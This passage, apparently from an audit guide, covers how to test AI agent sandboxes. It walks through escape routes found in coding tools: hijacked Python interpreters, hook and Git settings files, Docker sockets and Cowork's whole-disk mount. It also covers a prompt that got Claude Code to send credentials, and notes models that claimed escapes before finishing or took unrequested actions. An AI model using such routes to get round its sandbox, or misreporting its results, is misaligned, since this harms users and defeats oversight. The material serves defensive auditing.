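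A frontend can avoid the weakness by loading images only from a fixed list of servers, whatever the conversation contains. The document assistant does this, and a test image from another server did not load. The auditor should repeat that test with an address that appeared earlier in the chat. The auditor should also check each server on the list in the same way as the sandbox's permitted services, including whether it forwards requests or lets outsiders read its logs.

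### The checks in order

The auditor needs a domain, a name server and a web server whose logs they can read, two test accounts, and harmless marker text. They first send requests from outside the sandbox to confirm that the servers log them. Otherwise, an empty log would not show that the sandbox had blocked a request. Each later result should come from the receiving server's log.

| Order | Check | Expected result |
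|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact the auditor's servers from an ordinary computer | Both the name lookup and the web request appear in the logs |
| 2 | From the sandbox, connect to the web server by name and by numerical address | No connection arrives |
| 3 | From the sandbox, look up a new, unique name under the auditor's domain | No lookup reaches the name server |
| 4 | Repeat checks 2 and 3 in the strictest network mode and after every change of policy during a session | Nothing arrives, and connections opened earlier stop working |
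| 5 | Request hosts that resemble approved names, including names with invalid characters | The filter refuses them, and the proxy's log shows the same host checked and contacted |
| 6 | Send a harmless file to each permitted service with the second account's key | The proxy or service refuses it, and no file appears in the second account |
| 7 | Give the proxy a worthless key and change the destination after approval | The key does not arrive, and the user has to approve the new destination |
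| 8 | Ask each permitted service that can fetch or forward content to contact the auditor's server | No request arrives, or the service goes into the inventory as an open route |
| 9 | Display an answer with an image link to the auditor's server, first with a new address and then with one already in the chat | The browser requests neither image |

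## Checking what the host shares with the sandbox and trusts from it

A sandbox can block every outbound connection and still leave the host exposed, because an agent usually works on files that the host also uses. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to write only inside the user's project folder. If it writes a file there, a program outside the sandbox, such as the user's code editor, may later run that file or load settings from it with the user's full permissions.

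The agent has stayed within its limits throughout. The sandbox restricts the agent's commands but not the editor. This path takes up two cells in the grid of flows, one from the sandbox to the project folder and one from the folder to the editor. The second doesn't involve the model, so Wu and colleagues' method would leave it out. A team that checked only the first would find the agent writing where it is allowed to.

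### Seven findings in four coding tools

Researchers at Pillar Security published a series about this pattern on 20 July 2026. Cohen and colleagues summarise seven findings in Codex, Antigravity, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent). They sort them into four failure modes:

- *Denylists.* The sandbox allows every operation except those on a list, and the list leaves something out.
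- *Project settings that work as code.* The agent writes a file that tells an outside program what to run.
- *Commands trusted by name*, as with "git show" in Codex.
- *Privileged local services.* A program already running on the host does things for the agent that the agent may not do itself.

| Finding | Tool | Failure mode | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS sandbox rules that allowed whatever they didn't forbid | Antigravity | Denylist | No patch reported in July 2026 |
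| Task file that the editor later ran | Antigravity | Project settings | No patch reported in July 2026 |
| Python environment | Cursor | Project settings | Version 3.1.2 |
| Git settings kept under another name | Cursor | Project settings | Version 3.0.0 |
| Hook settings | Cursor | Project settings | Version 3.0.0 |
| Options of "git show" | Codex | Command trusted by name | Version 0.95.0 |
| Docker socket | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Local service | Cursor 3.0.0; none reported for the other two |

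The entries for Antigravity come from The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which reports that Google judged both flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them. Cursor's fixes came in two steps. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) says version 3.0 was released on 2 April, but users who installed it were still exposed to the Python flaw. Pillar's own summary lists the Docker finding as fixed, but it was fixed only in Cursor.

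Pillar sells a monitoring product that records what an agent wrote and which program outside the sandbox then read it, so the company has a commercial reason to present this handoff as the main problem. Cursor published advisories for three of the four flaws in its product, and OpenAI fixed the one in Codex, so readers don't have to take Pillar's word that the individual flaws exist. But the researchers set out to find escapes, so their series can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are in coding tools generally.

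### The Python environment

Python projects often have a virtual environment, a folder with the packages the project needs and its own copy of the Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code). Cursor comes with Microsoft's Python extension. When the user opens a project, the extension looks for virtual environments and runs the interpreter in each one to check its version.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3* (Lisichkin, 2026) found that the extension did this outside Cursor's sandbox, and that the agent inside could replace the interpreter with another program, which the extension then ran with the user's privileges. The user didn't have to restart anything, because creating a new environment also triggered a search.

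The extension's design makes sense if the user or an installer put the interpreter there. But Cursor's agent could put it there too, and no rule stopped a program outside the sandbox from running a file the agent had written. An auditor could have found this missing constraint by listing the programs that start when a project opens and the files each one runs.

Blocking writes to the folders where developers usually keep their environments would not have helped, because the extension recognises an environment by its files, whatever the folder is called. Lisichkin confirmed this with a test file that recorded which program had run it. The extension ran the file from folders called "data_cache" and "build_output".

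Lisichkin suggests either turning off the automatic search or preventing the agent from creating or changing the files that make up an environment. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), published on 11 August, rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 and confirms the fix in version 3.1.2 for macOS.

### The workspace hook

A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically at a set moment, for example when an agent finishes its turn. Claude Code reads hooks from settings files in a project's ".claude" folder, and Cursor accepted the same files. Cohen and colleagues found that Cursor's agent could write one of these files from inside the sandbox. When the turn ended, Cursor's hook handler read the file and ran the command outside the sandbox without asking the user.

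Here the outside program trusted a settings file, whereas the Python extension had trusted a program, but the damage could be the same. Cursor would have applied the sandbox and its approval rules if the agent had tried to run the command directly. The agent avoided both by writing the command into a file.

Cursor had adopted Claude Code's format and the risk that came with it. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes similar behaviour in Claude Code. After the researchers agreed to proceed with a project, the hooks in its settings ran without further confirmation. An auditor should therefore check which other tools' settings a product reads, since a team that protects its own settings folder may have overlooked theirs.

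Cohen and colleagues propose an approval request that names both the command and the file it came from. They consider running hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands a stronger protection, which would also cover users who approve requests without reading them. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) reproduces the public record, which rates the flaw 8.5 and lists version 3.0.0 as the fix.

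### A rule about a file name

Cursor protected one file that it knew to be dangerous, which holds Git's settings for a project. These settings can name programs for Git to run, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records an earlier flaw, fixed in Cursor 2.5, that let an agent write them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sandbox rule against writing to the file at its usual path. But Git also lets a project keep its settings in a folder with a different name, which the rule didn't cover.

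The outside reader was Cursor's Git extension, which automatically looks for new projects and runs Git on them. Git then ran the program the agent had named in the settings. The rule that should have prevented this was a weak constraint. To catch such mistakes, the auditor can write down what a rule is supposed to protect, then check the tool's documentation for every place the tool may store it.

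### A local service that acts for the agent

Some programs on the host carry out requests from any program that can connect to them. One example is the background service of Docker, which runs containers. It has a socket, a special file that other programs connect through. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that the service runs with administrator rights and can share any host folder with a container. Access to the socket therefore amounts to administrator rights on the host. AI-Jail, a sandbox tool, now withholds access to the socket unless the user opts in and sees a warning.

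Lisichkin (2026) tested Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI on macOS in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*. All three avoided the denylist problem by forbidding everything they didn't explicitly allow. But when network access was on, each agent could reach Docker, which could start a container that read and wrote the user's whole home folder, even though the agent's own process never wrote outside the project.

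Because macOS treats a connection to a local socket as network use, a user who turned on network access to download packages could also be giving the agent access to Docker without realizing it.

The sandbox had applied its file rules correctly, but no rule limited what Docker would do at the agent's request. Like Hardy's compiler, Docker used its own authority for a program that lacked it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) confirms Cursor's fix and adds that the vulnerability requires both Docker Desktop and a companion tool, the Dev Containers CLI, on the Mac. OpenAI filed the report as informational and says Codex denies such sockets by default. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation covers the risk. Users of those two tools should check whether their settings allow the connection.

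### SharedRoot: a whole disk behind one permission

The host can also expose its files by sharing them directly with the sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Cowork shows that the amount shared can matter a lot.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes two environments on the user's computer. The agent loop, which handles the conversation and reads files, runs directly on the device, where the application enforces rules about which folders the user has connected. The code Claude writes runs in a Linux virtual machine.

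Accomplish AI disclosed a way out of that virtual machine on 23 July 2026 and named it SharedRoot. The Hacker News reports that Cowork had shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine, with read and write access. Only root, the virtual machine's administrator account, could see this share, and each session ran under an ordinary account.

The researchers used a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, to gain root from an ordinary session. They connected one folder and sent a short message, and the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission request appearing. The agent had the logged-in user's rights, which would include access to login keys and cloud credentials.

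Two faults combined here, and they need different remedies. The kernel flaw was an isolation defect, and the kernel's developers had released a patch in mid-June, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. The headline uses "zero-day" loosely, since the term usually means a flaw with no patch yet. But a virtual machine stays exposed until someone updates the kernel inside it.

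The mount was a missing constraint. The user had connected one folder, but no rule limited the share to that folder.

With the mount in place, one permission check in the kernel separated the agent from the whole disk. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI calls the kernel flaw "one bug in a category" and expects others like it. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder, an attacker who gained root would have controlled the virtual machine but reached no host files beyond those the agent could already use. Anthropic's view seems to have been roughly that the mount was harmless by itself, because a perfect kernel would have prevented the harm. SOCRadar reports that Anthropic classified the submission as informative and described the researchers' further advice as defence in depth, meaning extra layers behind the main protection.

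Anthropic did not issue a direct fix. Newer versions of Cowork avoid the problem by running code in the cloud by default, but people who chose to run it locally were still exposed when The Hacker News published its article. The article also calls the flaw patched, which could mislead those users. Accomplish AI estimated that 500,000 people had been running local sessions. The researchers tested their own Mac, and SOCRadar found no confirmed case of anyone else exploiting the flaw.

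Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the share read-only. A read-only share would still let an attacker read credentials, and it works only if the host enforces the restriction. RustSec describes a flaw in another sandbox program, boxlite, which made its shares read-only from inside the sandbox. Code in the sandbox had enough privileges to remove that restriction and write to the host. Since version 0.9.0, boxlite has enforced it from outside the sandbox.

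The host program that serves the shared files also needs limits. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) concerns Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Before version 3.31.0, one configuration ran the file-sharing program as root on the host with no confinement, so an attacker with root inside the virtual machine could also get root on the host. The developers of clawk, a small project that gives coding agents their own virtual machines, say they never mount the host's file system.

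### Listing writable paths and their outside readers

For a coding agent, the auditor can extend the inventory of flows in this order:

1. List every path the agent can write. Include temporary folders, package caches and places where it can create new files, since an outside program may react to a file that didn't exist before.
2. For each path, find every program outside the sandbox that reads it and note when it does so.
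3. Mark the readers that execute the file or load settings from it. Settings count because they can name a program to run.
4. List the mounts. For each, record which folders it covers, whether the sandbox can write to it, and whether the host or the sandbox enforces those limits.
5. List the sockets and local services the agent can reach, the account each one runs under, and what it will do on request. Besides Docker, Cohen and colleagues mention package managers, cloud command-line tools, build services, emulators and local databases.

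A marked reader or a reachable service is a finding if no rule in code limits what the agent can make it do.

The second step usually takes the longest, because nobody keeps a list of everything that reads a project folder. The auditor can set the operating system to log which programs open files there, then open the project, let the agent finish a turn, save a change with Git and run a build. A short test will miss programs that run only daily or weekly, so the log should cover a longer period too.

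The table applies the first three steps to a hypothetical Python project. Its first four rows are based on Pillar's cases before any fix.

| What the agent can write | Outside reader | When it reads | Runs it or loads settings? | Constraint needed | Would a code review show the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual environment | Editor's Python extension | The project opens, or a new environment appears | Runs it | The extension runs only interpreters that the agent cannot change | Usually not, since teams keep environments out of shared code |
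| Git settings, wherever Git keeps them | Editor's Git extension; the user's own Git commands | The editor scans for projects; the user runs Git | Loads settings that can name programs | The agent cannot write them, or the editor ignores those entries | No, since Git leaves them out of the project's history |
| Hook settings | The editor's hook feature | The agent's turn ends | Loads commands and runs them | Hooks run in the agent's sandbox | Often not, if the file holds one person's settings |
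| Editor's task file | The editor's task feature | The editor starts a task | Loads commands and runs them | The user approves each new or changed task | Yes, if the team shares the file |
| Build script | The user's terminal; a build server | The next build | Runs it | Someone reads the change first, and the build has few privileges | Yes |
| README | Editor's preview; later agent sessions | Someone opens it, or an agent reads it | Neither | Text in the file cannot authorise an action | Yes |

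The last column shows where a person might catch a bad change. The changes that ran code with the least warning are also the ones a reviewer is least likely to see. josephtlucas's *venv Injection* points out that someone can alter packages inside a virtual environment without any noticeable change to the developer's code, and that nothing reaches the shared repository.

The build script needs a different answer, because a rule against executing it would make the agent useless for work that depends on the build. The auditor can still check what the build has access to. A build server is often a separate machine that holds the credentials for publishing the software, so the search for readers should extend beyond the developer's computer.

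The README can carry a hostile instruction from one agent session into the next, even though it doesn't run anything. It is the only one of the six rows whose danger depends on how the model responds.

### Automatic tools and the people behind project files

Developers have good reasons to want these automatic programs, such as Git's file monitor. GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022) explains that a routine Git command has to search the entire project for changes, and a large project may contain millions of files. A monitor that tracks changes avoids the search. Cohen's Git finding used the setting that chooses this monitor.

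Project files could run code long before AI agents existed. longform.social quotes Assaf Levkovich, a researcher at Novee Security, who attributes a Cursor flaw to the way Git's features interact and not to Cursor's core logic. Levkovich adds that the interaction becomes exploitable once an agent runs Git on its own in a repository it doesn't control.

Cohen and colleagues reply that a person used to write these files, other people reviewed them, and the team could ask a developer who broke a colleague's machine why it happened. That is a fair description of a team's own task files and build scripts, but people were less careful with the rest. Installers have long filled project folders with code that nobody on the team read, and a project downloaded from a stranger may already contain hostile settings. On its company blog, grith describes research by Manifold Security, published on 1 September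 2026, that found eight ways to run code in seven coding agents through Git's monitor setting. Four were unpatched at the time.

A developer decides whether to trust a project when opening it. An agent may change the project's files an hour later, after reading a web page or a dependency's README, and the editor will still run programs automatically based on the earlier decision. A sandbox also creates an expectation of safety that an installer never did. If a vendor tells users that the agent can't run commands on their machine without approval, but the agent can do so through Git, the vendor's claim is false even if the vendor didn't design Git.

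The need for speed is a better reason to keep these tools than to leave them unconstrained. The monitor that GitHub describes is built into Git, so a project can be fast without naming its own monitoring program. In grith's test, an ordinary Git command ran the hostile program named in the project's settings, even with a widely recommended protection from 2022 switched on. It did not run the program when the caller blanked the monitor setting, as Claude Code does each time it calls Git. Cohen suggests that an editor do the same when it scans for projects on its own, which would keep the commands that developers type themselves as fast as before.

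## Testing whether a constraint exists and whether it holds

Many of the checks so far end with an attempt that should fail, such as connecting to the auditor's server or writing outside the project folder. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a constraint exists, because the model may have refused to try or the test program may have been broken. Even if a constraint did stop the attempt, a more determined attempt might succeed.

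### Three steps for each flow

Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT by identifying a constraint that security required, verifying that it existed, and then attacking it. For a row in the inventory of flows, their method works like this:

1. *Name the constraint.* Write it as a statement that a test could prove false. "Sessions are isolated" is too vague. "Code running in one chat cannot list, read or change a file uploaded in another chat" is specific enough.
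2. *Check that it exists.* Attempt the forbidden operation in the plainest way. If it succeeds, the constraint is missing and there is nothing to attack. Attempt a permitted version as well, since a test that fails at both is broken.
3. *Try it under adversarial conditions.* Look for cases the rule's author may not have considered, such as another name for the same file, an unusual option, or the same request arriving from a web page. If one gets through, the constraint is weak.

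The third step can reverse the verdict. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a project that collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran the proposals in a sandbox to see which worked. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists were fragile. Most would probably have passed the second step, since a list normally blocks the exact command it names.

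### When the model refuses

If the model declines a request, no tool call reaches the harness, so the test doesn't exercise the software behind the model. Wu and colleagues took GPT-4's refusal to link to an outside image as evidence of a constraint, which was reasonable for a rule about what the model may write. The refusal could not have revealed the separate check on what the frontend loads, which they found in the browser's traffic.

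A model can also refuse some requests and carry out many similar ones. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, asked seven models from OpenAI and Google to run code that would use up their interpreter's processor time, memory or disk space. OpenAI's o4-mini refused the most prompts (7.1 percent) but also completed the most (70.2 percent). An auditor who saw only a few of the refusals might have assumed that the interpreter had limits.

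The auditor tests the constraint by running the same operation without the model. If the sandbox should enforce the rule, the auditor puts the operation in a short script and runs it in the sandbox, under the same account, settings and network policy as the model's code. Running the script in a developer's own terminal could give the wrong answer, because that terminal may have more access.

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) built the *SandboxEval* test suite this way. They ran it on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, and on a research laptop. Code on Dyff could not contact outside servers or shut the system down, but on the laptop it could do both. No model took part in the tests, so model behaviour could not explain the difference.

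A script running inside the sandbox bypasses the harness, so it cannot test harness rules such as path checks or approvals. To test those, the auditor can replace the model with a stub, a small program that always returns the same tool call, and watch what the harness does with it.

| With the model | Same operation without the model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | Succeeds | Only the model prevents it |
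| Model refuses | Software blocks it | Code enforces the rule, whatever the model does |
| Model tries and software blocks it | Software blocks it | Code enforces the rule |
| Model tries and software blocks it | Succeeds in the sandbox | The harness probably blocked it, so test the harness with a stub and look for routes around it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The constraint is missing |

An outside auditor of a hosted product may be unable to run anything in the sandbox except through the model. The closest substitute for running a script directly is to upload it, ask the model to run it unchanged, and confirm from the output that it did. If the model refuses, the auditor should record the constraint as untested.

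### A canary test for file isolation

The leftover file in ChatGPT is a good case for testing with a canary marker. The auditor needs two accounts and a custom GPT, or another third-party assistant, built with the second account.

The marker is a random phrase in both the name and the contents of a small text file. Each row of the table below gets a new phrase, so a match identifies which upload it came from. A fixed script should search for the phrase by listing every folder it can reach and looking inside the files. Asking the model whether it can see the file is unreliable, because a memory feature could carry the phrase into a new chat without the file, and the model could overlook a file that is there.

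| Where to look | When | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | Right after the upload | The script finds the marker. Otherwise the search is faulty and the other results mean nothing |
| A second session on the same account | While the first is open | The script finds neither the name nor the contents, unless the user chose to share files |
| The second account's GPT, used from the first account | While the first session is open | The script finds no marker, and writing a file with the same name leaves the original unchanged |
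| The second account | While the first session is open | The script finds no marker on the disk or in any service that both sandboxes can reach |
| Every place that could return the file before deletion | After deleting the file and, in a separate run, the chat | None of them returns it once the provider's stated deletion period has passed |

A container may reset when idle, as Rehberger observed in ChatGPT. If the auditor waits until the next day to open the second session, a reset may have deleted the file even though nothing separates the sessions. Repeating the test on different days also helps, in case the provider sometimes gives a session a used container and sometimes a new one.

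To test deletion, the auditor has to find a route that returns the file beforehand, such as its download link, the account's list of files, or the operator's view of the storage, and try it again afterwards. If the second session couldn't see the file before deletion, its absence there afterwards doesn't show that the file was deleted. An outsider can show only that the file is no longer accessible, because copies may remain in backups that only the operator can check.

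Wu and colleagues deleted the first chat before they looked for the file. They found it, so this single test showed that neither the deletion nor the boundary between sessions had removed access. If the file had been missing, they could not have told which of the two had removed access. Looking for the file both before and after the deletion avoids this problem.

The auditor can use the same marker to test the opposite direction. They place it in the GPT's knowledge files, use that GPT from the first account, and then search for the marker from another GPT, where it should not appear.

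### How many trials a rule in the model needs

If an action that should be blocked clearly succeeds even once, the constraint is missing or weak. Showing that a constraint holds takes more work, particularly when the model enforces it.

Suppose the model breaks a rule with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, the auditor looks for the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For 300 trials:

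(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A model that never failed in 300 trials could therefore still fail about 1 percent of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The table extends the calculation. Its last column uses the price Chua reported for OpenAI's interpreter in 2025, about $0.03 per session, and excludes the cost of the model's tokens.

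| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts at that rate | Session cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | $0.90 |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | $9 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | $90 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | $900 |

These numbers apply only to the kind of request the auditor tried, so 300 runs of one prompt only measure results for that prompt. Even a set of varied prompts may be less diverse than its size suggests. For example, 1,200 of Chua's 1,260 prompts came from combining 60 tasks with 20 cover stories.

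A small change in a prompt's wording can also greatly change the result. Rashidi describes a benchmark that measures how often agents take actions without being asked. Claude Code's measured rate was 0.0 percent when the prompt stated which actions it was authorised to take, and 17.1 percent when that statement was removed. Testing only with the statement in place would not have revealed this behaviour, however many trials were run.

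The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success. But an attacker who sees how the model responded can keep the parts of a prompt that worked and change the rest, which may raise the chance with each attempt. Once a prompt works reliably, the attacker can reuse it on other people.

This advantage is hard to measure from published figures. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If 100 independent attempts each had exactly a 0.1 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 9.5 percent of the time, so the adaptive attackers appear to have done worse than independent attempts would.

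Rounding could account for the difference, since a single-attempt rate of 0.055 percent would give about 5.4 percent after 100 attempts. A mix of easy and hard scenarios could also account for it. If attackers had a 2 percent chance per attempt in one scenario out of twenty and no chance in the others, the average single-attempt rate would be 0.1 percent, but 100 attempts would succeed in only about 4 percent of scenarios. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much adapting helped, though they show that a single-attempt rate can understate the risk from repeated attempts by a factor of fifty or more.

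### Twenty-four of twenty-five

A single well-chosen prompt can succeed almost every time. In Anthropic's credential exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted a hostile prompt into Claude Code. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for this prompt's success rate is about 80 percent to just under 100 percent. The researcher wrote the prompt to succeed, so the result doesn't estimate how often Claude leaks credentials in general. It also isn't comparable with the 0.1 percent figure, which comes from a benchmark of many attacks.

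An approval request might not have helped either. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, although most of those prompts were presumably for harmless actions.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials out of reach. A script can test both safeguards without a model by trying to read a dummy credentials file in the usual folder and then trying to send a marker to the auditor's server. Trials of rules that depend on the model should include hostile text in the user's own message as well as in files and web pages.

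After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team then added a canary string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Auditors who keep a collection of hostile test prompts have the same problem and should store the prompts where no agent can read them.

### What four benchmarks measure

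Several public benchmarks have "sandbox" or "interpreter" in their descriptions, but they test different things.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2 (2024) | The model's willingness | Asks models to attack an attached interpreter, and another model judges the answers | 35% average compliance |
| SandboxEval (2025) | The environment | Runs 51 hand-written scripts without a model | Dyff blocked all outside communication but exposed some environment variables |
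| CIRCLE (2025) | The model with its interpreter | Sends 1,260 prompts and runs the code the model writes | Refusals between 0.5% and 7.1% |
| SandboxEscapeBench (2026) | The model's ability to escape | Puts an agent in 18 deliberately flawed container set-ups | Models often escaped through common misconfigurations |

CyberSecEval 2, from Meta, is now mainly of historical interest because its figure describes models from 2024. Even with newer models, its results would not show whether the attacks a model agrees to write would work, or whether the sandbox connected to the model has any protection if the model refuses.

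SandboxEval is the closest to an audit. Rabin and colleagues found that code on Dyff could read environment variables containing keys and internal addresses, which prompted a review of whether the code needed them. Some results are indirect because the researchers checked whether the code had permission to do something dangerous without doing it. They also read the results from inside the sandbox, where an error doesn't prove that no name lookup reached an outside server, as the AgentCore case showed.

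CIRCLE's results don't separate the model's behavior from the provider's limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview timed out on 65.1 percent of prompts. Chua treats timeouts as signs of possible resource exhaustion but also notes that Google stops code after 30 seconds. If that limit ended the program, a constraint in code held.

SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether an agent can retrieve a protected file from outside its container. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains that the scenarios cover the software that manages containers, the software that runs them, and the kernel. Each container sits inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes still can't reach a real system. Retrieving the file is a better measure of success than the agent's own report, since some models claimed success before they had finished,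 according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

The largest models also solved some scenarios of intermediate difficulty, and their success rose when they had more tokens. None solved the hardest scenarios, and every escape used a weakness that was already public. AISI published these results in March 2026 and expected models to improve, so the results aren't a safe guide to what current models cannot do. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the accompanying paper, advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

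SandboxEscapeBench does include two of the interface flaws from the coding tools, exposed Docker sockets and writable host folders. But none of the four benchmarks tests for:

- a file that stays readable from another session, GPT or account
- data left for another sandbox in a shared service
- an upload to an approved service under a stranger's account
- an image address that carries private text to the user's browser
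- approval that arrives as text the model reads
- a project file that a program on the host later runs

Rabin and colleagues cite the ChatGPT file case, but none of their 51 tests opens a second session. Adding more tests can't reveal that flaw if each one examines only a single sandbox.

The defences are also hard to compare. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found none that compared an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate valid sequences of tool calls and realistic user scenarios, and found significant gaps in what existing tests of agents' tool calls covered. Passing one of those test suites is therefore weak evidence about sequences the suite doesn't include.

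### Automated audits of tool interfaces

Rabin and colleagues had small language models write their tests, but most of the generated tests would not run without repair. By 2026, researchers were using larger models to automate much more of an audit.

Missing constraints are hard to detect automatically because scanners usually search for dangerous patterns in the code, and as *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out, a missing condition isn't in the code. The paper suggests checking whether an action follows the ownership rules that the program appears to enforce elsewhere. For example, if nine functions check who owns a file before opening it and a tenth doesn't, the tenth is worth inspecting.

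Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, automated something close to the flow inventory. Their system maps an agent's components and the calls and data that pass between them, then marks known weaknesses and existing protections on the map. It traces paths from places where outsiders can supply text to operations such as running a command. If time is short, it ranks the paths by a score:

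priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × path length

The system scales both quantities relative to the highest value among the paths. It then tests the paths on the running agent, with the agent's protections on, in conversations of up to five turns.

Lv and colleagues found 70 paths in five open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, which security experts then reviewed. Audits averaged about 40 minutes per agent. Their system also found 15 of 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, with no false alarms, while the same language model working alone found at most two.

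Only some of the 44 are missing rules in code. In Roo-Code, a patch could change files outside the project folder, which a check on file paths would prevent. In Aider, a hostile coding standard led the model to write unsafe database queries, which the model itself was expected to avoid. A path that the system failed to confirm may still be unsafe, since a different wording or a sixth turn might have worked.

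*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tests tools by calling their code directly, without the model, and treats every argument as untrusted. It takes each rule from the tool's own description. For example, a tool described as reading "a file within the workspace" shouldn't open one anywhere else. Its program generates arguments that have the correct form but break the rule, then monitors which files the tool opens or which servers it contacts. A language model helps match rules to arguments, but ordinary code checks whether the tool broke a rule.

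They ran this on 273 MCP servers and found 508 candidate bugs. After manual review, they rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 reproducible bugs in 118 servers. These vary a lot in severity. In the largest group, with 115 bugs, a tool repeats unsafe input in its output, and another 58 bugs let a caller insert misleading text into logs. But 64 let a caller reach files outside the intended folder, the same kind of flaw as in Anthropic's reference file server.

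Other analysers flagged different sets of servers. CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, flagged 95 of the 273 servers, but only 56 of those were among Ananto and colleagues' 118. The results differ partly because the programs check for different things, so a clean result from one doesn't show that a server is free of problems.

A program that derives rules from descriptions can test only the rules those descriptions mention. If nobody wrote that a tool must serve one customer at a time, a person still has to name that constraint. The sample also left out many servers that needed passwords or outside services to run. A connector to a real mailbox would normally be among them, so its auditor would have to provide a test mailbox before an automated check could reach the most important code.

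## Deciding whether a gap is a vulnerability

A test can show that a file appeared in the wrong session or that a name lookup left the sandbox, but someone still has to decide whether that is a vulnerability. The vendor usually decides first. Researchers and vendors often agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. The label affects whether the vendor repairs the product, pays the researcher and tells its customers.

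### What the vendors decided

| Behaviour | Vendor's decision | What changed in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Code running inside ChatGPT's sandbox | Intended feature, outside the bug bounty | Nothing |
| DNS lookups from AgentCore's Sandbox mode | Intended | Documentation first, then the route itself in April 2026 |
| Two escapes from Antigravity's sandbox | Valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit | No patch reported in July 2026 |
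| SharedRoot in Claude Cowork | Informative | Cloud execution became the default |
| Root access to Cowork's virtual machine on Windows | Not a qualifying security issue | No fix reported in July 2026 |
| Docker socket in Codex | Unintended, but informational | No fix reported |
| Docker socket in Gemini CLI | Documented risk | No fix reported |

OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes code that runs inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox. This exclusion is easy to defend because running code is what the tool is for. Anyone who reports an escape from the sandbox must include system details that show where the code ran. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, found these rules more useful than OpenAI's official documentation of the tool. The wording of the rules dates from November 2024 and may have changed.

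An auditor has to look at the reasons behind a label, because some of the other labels are hard to reconcile with what the vendors did. Amazon gave the DNS report a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, then said its service was operating as expected. OpenAI agreed that Codex's access to Docker was unintended and paid for the report, but declined to give it a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

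### The vendors' reasons and the researchers' replies

Amazon argued that the behaviour was intentional. In the statement published by BeyondTrust (2026), Amazon said that code in Sandbox mode needs name lookups to reach the company's S3 storage service. Customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode, where they configure a private network themselves.

But many customers could have chosen Sandbox mode when Amazon's documentation still described it as having no external access. Amazon later changed this to "limited external network access". This is fair to customers who read it before building anything, but it doesn't help those who had already given the sandbox access to confidential records. Amazon's eventual fix also suggests that the mode never needed to look up every domain name on the internet.

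Another common argument is that the attacker must already have a foothold. Armadin, a security company, found that a program on a Windows PC could impersonate Anthropic's software and run commands as root in Cowork's virtual machine, with the network filter off. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic rejected the report within four days because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

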